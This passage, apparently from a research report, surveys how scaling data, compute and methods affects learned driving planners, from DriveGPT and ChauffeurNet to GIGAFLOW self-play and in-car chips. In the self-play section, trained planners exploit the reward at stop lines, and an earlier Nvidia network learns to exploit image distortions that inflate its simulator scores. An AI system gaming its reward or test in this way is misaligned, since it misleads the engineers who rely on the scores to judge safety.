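*DriveGPT* (Huang, Wolff and colleagues, 2025), from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company, tested much larger networks than Waymo's on a similar task. The networks had between 1.5 million and 1.4 billion parameters and trained on up to 120 million recorded segments. Enlarging the network barely changed the loss when it trained on 21 million segments or fewer. With all 120 million, larger networks did better up to about 100 million parameters, beyond which they began to fit the training examples too closely.

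Loss fell in proportion to the number of segments raised to the power −0.102. Huang and colleagues estimated that reducing loss by another 10% would take 350 million more segments, nearly four times as many in total, and that a 20% reduction would take about 1.4 billion more. They concluded that data was the main bottleneck. Even with unlimited computers, a company using Cruise's recordings would have gained little, as measured by loss, from training a network of more than about 100 million parameters.

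How much a larger network helped depended on its architecture. Huang and colleagues compared their decoder, which generates a path one step at a time as a language model generates text, with one that outputs the whole path at once. The step-by-step decoder was worse in small networks but better in those above 8 million parameters. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM similarly grew with scale.

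The amount of data mattered less in an experiment on predicting video. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained networks to generate the next few seconds of footage from a car's front camera. For one medium-sized network, they kept the amount of training fixed and cut the footage from 5,500 hours to 55, so the network saw each clip many more times. The loss rose by only about 4%. They think repetition did little harm because the training method adds fresh random noise to a clip each time it appears. They expect larger networks trained for longer to need more footage.

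Besnier and colleagues also used their scaling law to forecast the loss of a network with nine billion parameters, eight times as large as any used to fit the law. The forecast was within 3.6% of the actual loss, but that error is large compared with the improvement of about 10% that the law predicted from the extra size. In any case, a network that can generate realistic footage can't necessarily drive.

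Recognising objects from raw sensor readings, which Waymo's 2025 experiment left out, seems to improve less regularly with scale. In *STELLAR*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Waymo perception networks of 25 to 483 million parameters on as many as 50 million examples with lidar, radar and camera data. Larger networks and more data always helped, but with diminishing returns, and the results didn't follow the straight line that language-model researchers often find. Li and colleagues offer several reasons: they enlarged only one component of the network, driving data is repetitive, and an automatic labeller trained on human labels had marked most of the objects.

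The need for human labels seems to be an important limit. A network with 96 million parameters scored 66.8 out of 100 on Waymo's public benchmark when trained only on the benchmark's own data. Training it first on the 50 million examples raised the score to 71.5, and adding a stage of training on 600,000 human-labelled segments raised it to 75.7. The labelled segments contributed nearly as much as a collection about eighty times as large, so more computing would not easily have replaced human labelling.

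### Why the closed-loop results disagree

The losses and errors described so far come from open-loop tests. When researchers let the networks drive in a simulator, some found that driving kept improving with scale, while others found that the improvement stopped.

Zheng and others at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and its academic partners reported the problem in 2024. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a model with camera and lidar inputs on up to four million demonstrations, about 30,000 hours of driving. Its open-loop error followed a power law with an exponent of −0.188, so doubling the data reduced the error by about 12%. In closed loop, scores for navigation and efficiency kept rising, but the gains in safety and comfort slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. (Baniodeh and colleagues'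 review of earlier work credits this study with a closed-loop power law as well, but it found none.)

Nvidia's networks stopped improving sooner. Naumann and colleagues tested them in a realistic simulator on two highway routes with hardly any traffic, and measured how far they drove before leaving the road. The distance grew with training data up to 256 hours and then stayed at about one kilometre, even though the open-loop error was still falling at 8,192 hours. Enlarging the planning part of the network didn't help, nor did making the training images look more like the simulator's.

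Waymo's result was more encouraging. Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained each network further to follow a route, then had it drive in 30-second simulated scenarios. Some of the other road users repeated their recorded movements, while others could react. Every tenth of a second, the network generated 128 possible paths, and the software chose one that was typical of the group and made good progress. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training compute grew, and the fitted curve again included a constant.

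| | Li Auto | Nvidia | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Cameras and lidar | Camera images | Output of perception software |
| Most driving used in training | About 30,000 hours | 8,192 hours | 447,000 hours |
| Closed-loop test | 100 reconstructed scenes, scored for safety, comfort and other qualities | Distance driven before leaving the road | Failures in 30-second scenarios with traffic |
| Effect of scale | Safety gains slowed after 200,000–700,000 demonstrations | No gain after 256 hours | Failures kept falling |

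Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, draws a stronger conclusion than the experiment allows. It says developers can "begin to know with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance, including on real roads. But the closed-loop tests took place only in simulation, and Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their compute budgets cover too narrow a range to establish a power law for driving performance.

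#### Explanations for the conflict

Baniodeh and colleagues argue that earlier researchers compared models that differed in architecture and training objective as well as size, which could have hidden the effect of scale. They used a simple architecture with few built-in assumptions and varied only its scale. Their criticism is reasonable for many earlier comparisons, but it doesn't explain Nvidia's result, because Naumann and colleagues also used a simple architecture and changed little except its size and the amount of data.

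Naumann and colleagues attribute their plateau partly to the drift problem in imitation learning, which more hours of competent driving do little to fix. They recommend adding recordings of recoveries or training the network in closed loop. Nvidia's 2016 network, which learned how to recover from shifted images of the road, drove ten miles of motorway without an intervention after training on about 72 hours of driving. Results from a real road and a simulator aren't directly comparable, but these suggest that examples of recovery can matter more than thousands of extra hours of driving.

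Zheng and colleagues point out that once a model follows human paths closely, small gains in accuracy rarely change whether the car is safe. Their training objective also contained no explicit traffic rules, so the model had to infer them from what drivers did. It could easily pick up the wrong cue, a mistake known as causal confusion. For example, a model might learn to brake when the car ahead brakes without learning that both cars should brake because of a red light.

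Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics showed that an open-loop test can miss this kind of mistake. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), they varied how much detail a planner received about its surroundings. With a grid of 100 by 100 squares, the planner completed 36% of the test routes in a simulator. When they trimmed the sides and merged the rest into a grid of 25 by 15, it completed 57%. The average open-loop error hardly changed, falling only from 1.45 metres to 1.43. They think the detailed grid let the planner memorise irrelevant landmarks. With an even coarser grid, however, results on both kinds of test got worse.

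Holtz and colleagues also found that the form of a planner's output affects how well it scales. If half of the recorded drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a planner that must output a single path can minimise its average error by aiming between the two, straight at the obstacle. A diffusion planner starts with random noise and refines it into a path, which can pass on either side. As the researchers added training data, the closed-loop gains slowed for single-path planners but not for a diffusion planner. *SimScale* (2025) reports a similar contrast from adding simulated driving to a fixed set of real recordings. One planner stopped improving, and then got worse, once it had as much simulated as real data, while a diffusion planner kept improving.

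This explanation fits the three company studies fairly well. Nvidia's network outputs a single path, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied methods that average in this way. Waymo's network can generate 128 different paths. But Waymo also had far more data, and its network used finished perception results, so it didn't have to interpret a simulator's artificial images. Nobody has changed these features one at a time in the same experiment, so the reason for the disagreement remains uncertain.

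If averaging is the main cause, these results favour the enabling-advances account. Models trained with some methods stop improving with more data while they still drive poorly, and changing the method can make more data useful again. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports that the training objective can also change how steeply performance improves with data. A defender of the weak compute-only account could still reply that engineers discovered these better methods because they were able to train large networks and see where they stopped improving.

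### From average error to rare crashes

None of these curves extends to the reliability a robotaxi needs. At the average speed in Waymo's recordings, about 12.5 mph, a 30-second scenario covers roughly a tenth of a mile. At the national average rate, a human driver would have a police-reported crash about once in five million such scenarios. Baniodeh and colleagues chose their test scenarios for being interesting and varied, so failures should be much more common than in ordinary driving. This makes the test useful for comparing networks, but nobody can convert its failure count into crashes per mile.

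Average loss can also make progress look slower than it is. Huang and colleagues increased their data from 2.2 million segments to 120 million. Their fitted law implies that the loss fell by about a third, while the share of planned paths that would have hit another road user fell by 80%. Enlarging the network from 94 million to 163 million parameters also reduced these collisions by about 8%, even though the loss had stopped improving. These results are a further reason to distrust Mobileye's figure of 10^40.

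However, the collision figures come from an open-loop test, and the gains were slowing. The first tenfold increase in data removed 73% of the collisions, and a further sixfold increase removed 27% of the rest. Huang and colleagues also let a network with 8 million parameters drive a real car through dense city traffic, where it planned a way around two double-parked vehicles. The drives showed that the network can run fast enough on a car's computer, but there were too few of them to establish how often it fails.

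Collecting the right examples may be more efficient than collecting more of everything. Zheng and colleagues increased the number of examples of one manoeuvre their model did badly, joining a main highway from a side road, from 643 to 1,485 while keeping the total amount of data constant. The error on that manoeuvre fell by 17%. By their scaling law, doubling the dataset would have reduced the average error by only 12%. They also trained the model without examples of certain combinations, such as steering around an obstacle at high speed. The model learned to handle the combination when it had enough data on high-speed driving and on obstacles separately.

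Other Nvidia researchers turned this idea into a procedure. Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, divided their recordings into types, fitted a scaling law to each, and repeatedly added whichever type was predicted to bring the largest improvement. Their method outperformed other ways of choosing data on a score based on compliance with driving rules, while using up to 80% less data. A scaling law therefore depends on how engineers select data as well as how much they have, and a company that only collects more of the same kinds of data may underestimate what its network could learn.

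Targeting works for problems that engineers can identify. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined whether a network trained on more data also learns to recognise danger. They trained an imitation-learning network on increasing numbers of nine-second scenes and tested it in a simulator. Its driving improved with data but levelled off at about 20,000 scenes, or 50 hours. They then used linear probing, which trains a simple classifier to predict a particular fact from a network's internal values. Here, the fact was where each nearby vehicle would be one to four seconds later.

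With more data, the network got better at disregarding distant vehicles, but it did not reliably pick out the most dangerous of the nearby ones. Before a collision, information about the vehicle it was going to hit became clear only in the last ten time steps, or one second, in which a car at 30 mph travels about 13 metres. A network trained by reinforcement learning crashed much less often, but in its few collisions the information also appeared late.

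When Jeon and colleagues also removed all the other vehicles from the simulator, the networks left the road more often, even though driving should have been easier. The networks had apparently come to rely on other traffic for purposes unrelated to avoiding it. Training on more scenes reduced this problem. The researchers also directly altered the imitation-learning network's internal predictions, correcting some and changing others to indicate an imminent collision. Its planned path changed appropriately in 36 of 59 cases, so the network could often plan around a danger once it had the right prediction.

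## Experiments that change the method or the source of experience

Scaling experiments keep the method fixed and add data or computing. Researchers have also changed the method while using the same recordings and roughly the same amount of computing. If the new method does better, the gap gives some idea of how much extra computing the old one would need to match it, if it could.

### Lines instead of pictures

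Around 2020, most networks that predicted traffic received the HD map as a picture. Software drew a top-down view of the lanes, crosswalks and vehicles in different colours, and a convolutional network processed the drawing like a photograph. The network had to recover the lanes and edges from pixels, although the map already listed them.

In *VectorNet*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2020) at Waymo and Google gave a network each lane edge, crosswalk and vehicle's past path as a chain of short arrows. Each arrow has a start, an end and labels such as the type of object. An average scene needed about 800 arrows, whereas the image network took in ten pictures of 160,000 pixels each. VectorNet first summarises each chain, then relates the chains to one another as a transformer does.

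Both kinds of network received the same map features and learned from the same recordings. The errors below are the distances between a vehicle's predicted and actual positions after three seconds, on Waymo's own data and on Argoverse, a public dataset.

| Network | Operations (billions) | Parameters | Error, Waymo data | Error, Argoverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 100 × 100 pixels | 0.66 | 246,000 | 1.32 m | 5.19 m |
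| Images of 400 × 400 pixels | 10.56 | 246,000 | 1.16 m | 4.96 m |
| The same, with larger convolution grids | 23.67 | 902,000 | 1.16 m | 4.74 m |
| 400 × 400 pixels, features gathered along the vehicle's past path | 10.56 | 246,000 | 1.00 m | 4.49 m |
| VectorNet | 0.04 per vehicle | 72,000 | 1.00 m | 3.67 m |

From the first row to the third, the number of operations grows 36-fold, but the error falls by only 12% on Waymo's data and 9% on Argoverse. Gathering features along the vehicle's path reduced the image network's error by more than that, without increasing its operation count. VectorNet matched the best image network on Waymo's data, which includes many stationary vehicles that are easy to predict. On Argoverse, whose creators selected interesting manoeuvres, VectorNet's error was 18% lower than that of the best image network.

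VectorNet repeats its calculation for every vehicle, so a typical scene of 30 vehicles takes about 1.2 billion operations, roughly a ninth of what the best image network needs. At the rate Dickmanns described, hardware would have taken nearly five years to improve by the same factor. That supports the weak enabling-advances account. The Argoverse result might support a stronger claim, since none of the image networks came close to VectorNet, but all of them were small and the test was open-loop.

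Line encoding was still in use in 2025. *Fine-Grained Behavior and Lane Constraints Guided Trajectory Prediction Method* (2025) credits VectorNet for its way of representing a scene, and the networks in Waymo's scaling experiment that year also received lane lines as input.

### Why small errors compound

VectorNet only predicted what other vehicles would do. Planning is harder because each decision a planner makes changes the situation it faces next.

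A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a planner trained by imitation makes ten decisions a second. In situations like those in its recordings, it makes a bad decision with probability *ε*. A bad decision takes the car somewhere the recordings don't cover, and from then on every decision is bad. Over a drive of *T* decisions, the expected number of bad ones is about

*ε* × *T*² / 2

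The square appears because a longer drive offers more chances to make the first mistake and leaves more time for other bad decisions to follow it. If *ε* is one in 10,000, a one-minute drive of 600 decisions will contain 18 bad ones on average. If the planner could always return to familiar situations within two seconds, each mistake would result in only 20 bad decisions, and the average would be 1.2. In an open-loop test, the average would be just 0.06, because the test puts the car back on the human driver's path after every decision.

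More recordings of good driving can reduce *ε*. Learning to recover makes the damage grow in proportion to *T* instead of *T*², so it helps more on longer drives. Real drivers constantly recover from small errors, so a real planner should do better than the worst case in this model.

#### ChauffeurNet's synthetic mistakes

Waymo's engineers ran into this problem with a planner that had learned from about 60 days of continuous human driving. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) reported that these 30 million examples were not enough for pure imitation, even though separate software handled perception and the final steering commands. The planner would get stuck behind a car parked on a narrow street, or hit it.

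One cause was a shortcut in the training data. The network's input included the car's recent path, which showed the car already slowing down as a human driver approached a stop sign. The network could learn to brake whenever the car had been braking, instead of learning to respond to the sign. Such a network would not start braking on its own. Bansal and colleagues hid the past path in half of the training examples, which forced the network to use other cues.

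Bansal and colleagues then altered recorded paths to create mistakes. They moved the middle of a path by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original destination. Pomerleau had done much the same for ALVINN by shifting and rotating images. Some of the new paths ran into other vehicles or off the road, so Bansal and colleagues added penalties for any overlap between the car and an obstacle or the roadside. These penalties let the network learn from crashes that were not in the recordings of human driving.

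They trained five versions with the same design and recordings, and tested each in 20 variations of several situations in a simulator:

| Training | Hit a parked car | Recovered after starting off-centre |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | About half the time | Never |
| With synthetic mistakes | About half the time | Half the time |
| With synthetic mistakes and penalties | About half the time | Half the time |
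| The same, with imitation given half the weight | About half the time | Always |
| The same, with imitation switched off for a random half of examples | 10% | Always |

The last version was clearly the best driver overall, although in two tests with a slow car ahead, it tried to swerve around the car and grazed the edge of the road. Yet the imitation-only version had a smaller open-loop error, so a scaling curve fitted to that error would have pointed engineers towards the worse planner.

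The best version drove a real car, though Bansal and colleagues acknowledged it was not yet fully competitive with conventional motion planning. Their result doesn't prove that imitation fails at every scale. Waymo's 2025 scaling experiment used about 300 times as many hours of driving, and its closed-loop failures were still falling, although the software could choose among 128 possible paths.

Synthetic mistakes can also mislead engineers. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a successor to the company's 2016 lane-following network. In 2019, the successor's simulator results kept improving while its driving on real roads became less stable. The engineers' first clue was that networks trained only to stay in lane performed perfect lane changes in the simulator. Shifting the training images to create synthetic mistakes had left faint distortions, and the networks had learned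 to steer to minimise them. The simulator shifted its images in the same way, so this steering improved the simulator results.

#### Adding reinforcement learning

In ChauffeurNet the engineers chose the mistakes in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning a network makes its own. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two approaches using more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco. Their network learned to maximise

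expected reward + *λ* × (log-probability of the human driver's actions)

where *λ* sets the weight of imitation. The reward could be very simple because imitation already taught the network to drive smoothly and make progress. It was zero while the car kept at least a metre away from other vehicles and the road edge, and became more negative as the car got closer.

Lu and colleagues used a separate classifier to rank ten-second scenes by how likely an existing planner was to crash or nearly crash in them. On the hardest scenes, a method combining imitation and reinforcement learning had 38% fewer failures (collisions or leaving the road) than imitation alone. It also did better than reinforcement learning alone, which swerved and accelerated abruptly. All the methods did best when trained on the hardest tenth of scenes, a set of 400,000, rather than the full collection of 6.4 million. When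 trained on only the hardest 1%, imitation did much worse, but the combined method still performed well.

The comparison holds the recordings constant but not the total amount of computing, because reinforcement learning also needs simulated driving. The other road users in these simulations repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so the simulations are poorly suited to teaching an unprotected left turn.

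### A driving rule from 2000 against learned planners

A year later, researchers in Tübingen found that a formula more than twenty years old could beat the learned planners they tested. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. Their formula, the Intelligent Driver Model, follows the centre of a lane and sets the acceleration to

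*a* × (1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*s**/*s*)²)

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s** the target gap. An engineer chooses the maximum acceleration *a* and the exponent *δ*, usually 4. On an empty road the car accelerates at almost the full rate until it nears *v*₀, then its speed levels off. If the gap shrinks below *s**, the last term exceeds 1 and the car brakes.

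Dauner and colleagues then improved the formula with some extra computation. Their planner runs it at five target speeds and three sideways positions, simulates the first four seconds of each of the 15 resulting paths, and picks the one with the best score for safety, progress and comfort. The simulation keeps every other road user's speed and direction constant. If even the best path would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

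All scores below run from 0 to 100. In the closed-loop test, other vehicles react to the car.

| Planner | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Urban Driver, learned | 50 | 82 |
| GC-PGP, learned | 55 | 83 |
| PlanCNN, learned | 72 | 64 |
| Small network given only the lane centre and the car's own motion | 54 | 86 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 77 | 38 |
| The 15-path version | 92 | 42 |

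The small network had the highest open-loop score in the table although it received no information about other road users. In closed loop, its errors accumulated and could take the car off the road. Open-loop scores could also understate how well the driving formula drove, because it sometimes chose a different lane from the human driver. An open-loop test counts that as a large error even if the car drives safely.

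Testing the strong compute-only account would mean running an old driving method on modern hardware in closed loop, and this experiment comes closer to that than any of the others. The old rule did well, and generating more paths raised its score from 77 to 92. But nuPlan supplied an accurate map and the exact position and speed of every vehicle, which no car of the 1990s had. Comparing many paths also adds to the old method, even if it takes little computation.

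The rule-based planner had two other advantages. The simulator's other vehicles also followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the same rule the planner used, and Dauner and colleagues' scoring formula closely resembled the benchmark's. The learned planners had trained on about 177,000 scenarios, a tiny number by industry standards. The 2023 result showed that learning had not yet proved better than rules for planning on a public benchmark. Within two years, a planner trained by self-play scored 93.8 on the same 1,118 scenarios, beating the 15-path planner.

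### Lower curves and steeper curves

A method that performs better at one scale may lose its advantage at another. In a scaling law, an invention can reduce the multiplying constant, which lowers the curve, or increase the magnitude of the exponent, which steepens it. In a hypothetical example with no irreducible error, the baseline's error is *D*^−0.2, where *D* is the amount of data. The lower curve is 0.8 × *D*^−0.2, and the steeper one is *D*^−0.25.

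| Data | Baseline error | Lower curve | Steeper curve | Extra data the lower curve replaces | Extra data the steeper curve replaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 3 times | None |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3 times | 3 times |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 3 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 3 times | 32 times |

Switching to the method with the lower curve always helps about as much as collecting three times as much data. A company that can easily record three times as much driving can do without the method. The advantage of the method with the steeper curve keeps growing as the dataset grows, so a researcher with a small dataset might reject the method that a large company most needs. In language, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM also grew with scale.

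*DriveVLA-W0* tests whether learning to predict images steepens the curve for driving. Its researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Yinwang started with models of seven or eight billion parameters, already trained on images and text from the internet. They trained these models to turn a front camera's images into a path. They suspected that a handful of path points per frame gives such a large network too little to learn from, so they trained a second version of each model to predict camera images as well. The car needn't generate these images while driving, so the extra task adds computation mainly during training.

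They compared the two versions on datasets of 70,000, 700,000 and 70 million frames, using one model design that converts images into tokens from a fixed vocabulary and another that works with continuous values. The table gives the effect of adding image prediction.

| Training frames | Path error, token design | Path error, continuous design | Collisions, token design | Collisions, continuous design |
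|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 4% lower | 20% lower | 3% lower | 12% lower |
| 700,000 | 4% higher | 5% lower | 8% lower | 11% higher |
| 70 million | 29% lower | 4% lower | 20% lower | 16% lower |

The token design's results fit the claim of a steeper curve. The last hundredfold increase in data reduced its path error by 34% with image prediction, but by only 4% without it. In the continuous design, the same increase reduced the error by 21% with image prediction and 22% without it, so the slope barely changed and the benefit of image prediction for path error shrank as data grew. The subtitle's claim that world models "amplify" the scaling law clearly holds for only one of the two designs.

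Three dataset sizes are also too few to distinguish a steeper curve from a lower irreducible error *E*, since either would make the percentage gain grow. The test set contained only 100 difficult scenarios, so the collision figures could easily shift by several percentage points.

*DriveVLA-W0* also enlarged TransFuser, an older type of driving network, from 50 million parameters to seven billion and replaced its image-processing part. With 70 million frames of training data, the larger network's path error was only 3% lower than the smaller one's, and its collision rate was 14% higher, so the added size brought almost no benefit.

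They also compared ways of producing the final path. On a public benchmark with about 100,000 training frames, a component that outputs the whole path at once scored best, and one that generates it step by step scored worst. With 70 million frames of the company's own data, the order reversed, and the step-by-step component had 35% fewer collisions. Scale is a likely reason, since Huang and colleagues had found a similar reversal when they enlarged Cruise's networks, but it may not be the only one, because the tests differed between the two datasets.

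### Driving learned without human examples

All the methods so far use recordings of human driving, and in several scaling experiments those recordings were the limiting factor. Self-play removes that limit because a company with more computers can generate more experience. Self-play therefore provides the strongest experimental support for the view that computing power alone was enough.

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a planner at Apple on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving, equal to about 9,500 years of driving, and no human driving data. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

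#### How GIGAFLOW works

The GIGAFLOW simulator runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One network controls all the road users, from pedestrians to trucks. Each starts at a random place on one of eight town maps and has to reach a random destination. The software also stretches, skews and mirrors the maps to make 128 variants. The network receives the road layout and the position, size and speed of nearby road users, but not where they are going.

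The reward gives one point for reaching a waypoint or destination. A collision costs

*α* + 0.1 × speed in metres per second

where *α* is a random number between 0 and 3 for each road user. A driver with *α* = 3 who hits something at 10 metres per second loses four points, as much as four waypoints are worth. Other terms penalise leaving the road, crossing a stop line at a red light, driving against traffic and braking or turning harshly.

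The weights of many of these terms vary at random too, so the simulated traffic includes cautious drivers, drivers who run red lights and a few who drive on the wrong side. The network receives the weights of the driver it controls, but not those of other drivers, so engineers can later make it drive carefully by changing the weights, without retraining it. To teach the other drivers to drive defensively, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had up to 5% of drivers occasionally fail to see other vehicles and up to 10% brake suddenly for no reason.

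With the method fixed, more experience brought new skills. In one test, a blockage forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After 100 million simulated steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they mostly avoided collisions, but cars in the far lanes couldn't get across. Those cars sometimes got across after ten billion steps and did so reliably after 100 billion. A harder test, in which road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without signals, took the full trillion steps.

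#### What it cost and how well it drove

At public cloud prices, GIGAFLOW costs less than $5 per million kilometres, or under $8,000 for the whole run. At the $180 an hour that *Autonomy 2.0* estimated for road testing, the same 9,500 years of driving would cost about $15 billion. By Dickmanns's rule of thumb, a similarly priced computer in 1995 would have been 100,000 to a million times slower. The run would have taken thousands of years, so nobody could have done this experiment then, whatever ideas they had.

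Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the same network on three public closed-loop benchmarks without training it on any of them:

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW | Best earlier result | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, long routes in invented towns | 94.7 | 88.3 | Hand-designed planner |
| nuPlan, recorded scenes | 93.8 | 92.2 | Planner that searches for paths with a diffusion model |
| Waymax, recorded Waymo scenes | 99.2 | At most 94.3 | Imitation learning |

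The gain on nuPlan is small. The difference on Waymax is more striking, because the earlier planner had trained on Waymo's recordings of human driving. It collided in 4.6% of scenes and GIGAFLOW's planner in 0.4%. (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues devised the combined Waymax score themselves, but the collision rate is the benchmark's own measure.)

They reviewed all 187 of the Waymax collisions and judged that their planner could have avoided only five. They attributed the rest to the benchmark, for example to scenes that began with vehicles already overlapping. The 44,097 scenes last eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total, so the planner had about one avoidable collision every 20 hours. The average American driver goes many thousands of hours between police-reported crashes. The two rates aren't comparable, because the scenes include merges, unprotected turns and sensor errors and may be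 much harder than ordinary driving. Still, a score of 99 on this benchmark doesn't establish that a car is safe enough to be a robotaxi.

In the GIGAFLOW simulator, the planner averaged three million kilometres between incidents, over three times the distance between police-reported crashes in the United States. However, every other car in that test ran the same network with the same cautious settings, so the result shows that the planner cooperates well with copies of itself.

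#### What the result presupposes

GIGAFLOW is fast partly because it doesn't render images. The network receives a map, a route and a list of objects already recognised by another system. The experiment therefore leaves out perception, the part of driving to which lidar and convolutional networks contributed most. Simulated noise stands in for sensor errors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that adding realistic camera images would substantially increase the computing needed for each kilometre, and that nobody can make claims about real roads until engineers have transferred such a planner to a car.

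GIGAFLOW's speed also required new methods. It divides each map into a grid, so to find which piece of road a vehicle is on, it checks only the pieces in the vehicle's own square. A simple simulator would compare the vehicle's position with thousands of one-metre pieces at every step. The training program also discards about 80% of the experience, keeping the moments when an action made a real difference to the expected reward. This filtering more than doubled the training speed. It also improved the planner's result on one of the CARLA tests, where performance levelled off much lower in a shorter run without the filter.

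GIGAFLOW's learning algorithm and the general layout of its network both date from 2017, so it gives little support to the strong compute-only account, which relies on the methods of the 1990s. It fits the weak account better, since researchers developed fast simulators for graphics processors once those processors were cheap and powerful. It also weakens any claim that planning needs huge collections of human driving data or a very large network. GIGAFLOW's planner and the second network that helps train it have six million parameters in total.

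*CaRL* (2025) also sought planners that improve with scale while learning from simple rewards. In February 2026, Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model for simulating self-driving. Waymo considers large closed-loop simulations essential because the surrounding traffic reacts when its car brakes or swerves, which makes reinforcement learning possible. The company says it has simulated tens of billions of miles, and a separate AI "critic" checks those miles for bad driving. GIGAFLOW's run covered about one billion miles, though a planner may learn much more from a mile in one simulator than from a mile in another.

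#### Driving among people

Self-play may also produce a driver that people find hard to predict, because copies of one network can settle on habits that work among themselves but confuse everyone else. *SPACeR* (2025) calls this divergence from human behaviour one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. It adds a reward for driving that a large model of human behaviour rates as likely. GIGAFLOW's planner was already fairly human-like by one measure. It scored 0.62 on a Waymo test of realistic traffic, where replayed human driving scores 0.72 and the best imitation methods score about 0.66.

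A little human driving can go a long way if the planner has few places to practise. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often planners caused a collision in tests against rule-driven traffic:

| Maps used for self-play | No human driving | 30 minutes of human driving | 3 hours of human driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42.8% | 33.1% | 37.3% |
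| 100 | 28.9% | 16.8% | 21.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.8% | – | – |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | – | – |
| 50,000 | 3.8% | – | – |

Half an hour of human driving helped more than three hours did. Increasing the number of maps from 100 to 1,000 helped more than either amount of human driving, and the rate of at-fault collisions stopped falling beyond 10,000 maps. Self-play removes the need for a company to record how people drive, but it may still require training on many different roads.

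GIGAFLOW's success has also been hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes planners that trained by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the researchers hope to put one on the road. The researchers used GIGAFLOW's ideas in a different simulator and tried both its type of network and a transformer. The planners negotiated intersections without collisions in purpose-built tests and almost always turned from the correct lane, but they fell short of GIGAFLOW on the CARLA and Waymax benchmarks. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic-light stop lines, and relied too much on other vehicles to make room for them. The researchers list scale, reward design, and the planner's incomplete view of its surroundings among the main challenges ahead.

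## Measurements of the computer inside the car

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained their self-play planner on eight graphics processors, and a company that wanted to train faster could rent eight hundred. The computer that drives the car can't be expanded this way. Waymo's has to fit in the boot and run off the car's battery, according to Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026).

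### Why a car can't compute like a data centre

Time is the strictest limit on the car's computer. At 30 mph a car travels 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second. A distant data centre might usually reply within that time, but if the connection dropped for two seconds during an unprotected left turn, the car would travel 27 metres without instructions. Waymo's cars make all real-time driving decisions on board, within milliseconds, according to the company's *A look under our trunk* (2026).

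The time limit also prevents a car's computer from batching, a method that makes data centres efficient. A chip has to fetch a network's parameters from memory before it can use them. A data centre can process 100 users' requests together, so it fetches each parameter only once for all of them. A car has only one scene to process at a time and can't wait to collect more.

The battery also limits how much power the computer can draw. Tesla's HW3 chip, which went into cars from 2019, draws about 36 watts. In ten hours of driving it uses 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or 0.7% of a 55-kilowatt-hour battery. A computer that drew ten times as much power would use nearly 7% of the battery in that time, which an owner might accept, but one that drew a hundred times as much would use about two-thirds of it.

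All the power the computer uses turns into heat, sometimes in a car that has been standing in the Phoenix sun. Waymo cools the computer with the car's own liquid cooling system. ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the company told Hot Chips, a conference for chip designers, that the liquid can be at 60°C.

Because a robotaxi has no human driver to take over, Waymo builds its computer as two independent halves. They normally share the work, but if one fails, the other can drive the car alone. Some of the hardware is therefore needed for safety, even if the car could normally drive without it.

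The cost of the computer matters more to companies with more cars. Waymo has about 4,000 cars, according to SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026), so using a computer that cost $1,000 more in each car would add about $4 million. The same increase for the roughly 4 million Teslas with HW3 would have added about $4 billion.

### Operations per second and memory bandwidth

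Manufacturers rate these computers in TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, where an operation is usually one multiplication or one addition. Nvidia's 2016 lane-following network had 27 million connections, and each needed one multiplication and one addition every time the network ran. Running it 30 times a second therefore took about 1.6 billion operations a second, or 0.0016 TOPS.

A chip's rating depends on how precise the numbers are. Multiplying two 8-bit whole numbers takes much less circuitry than multiplying two long decimals, so the same chip can do more 8-bit multiplications each second. Waymo's new chip, for example, performs 160 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers and 80 trillion with 16-bit ones.

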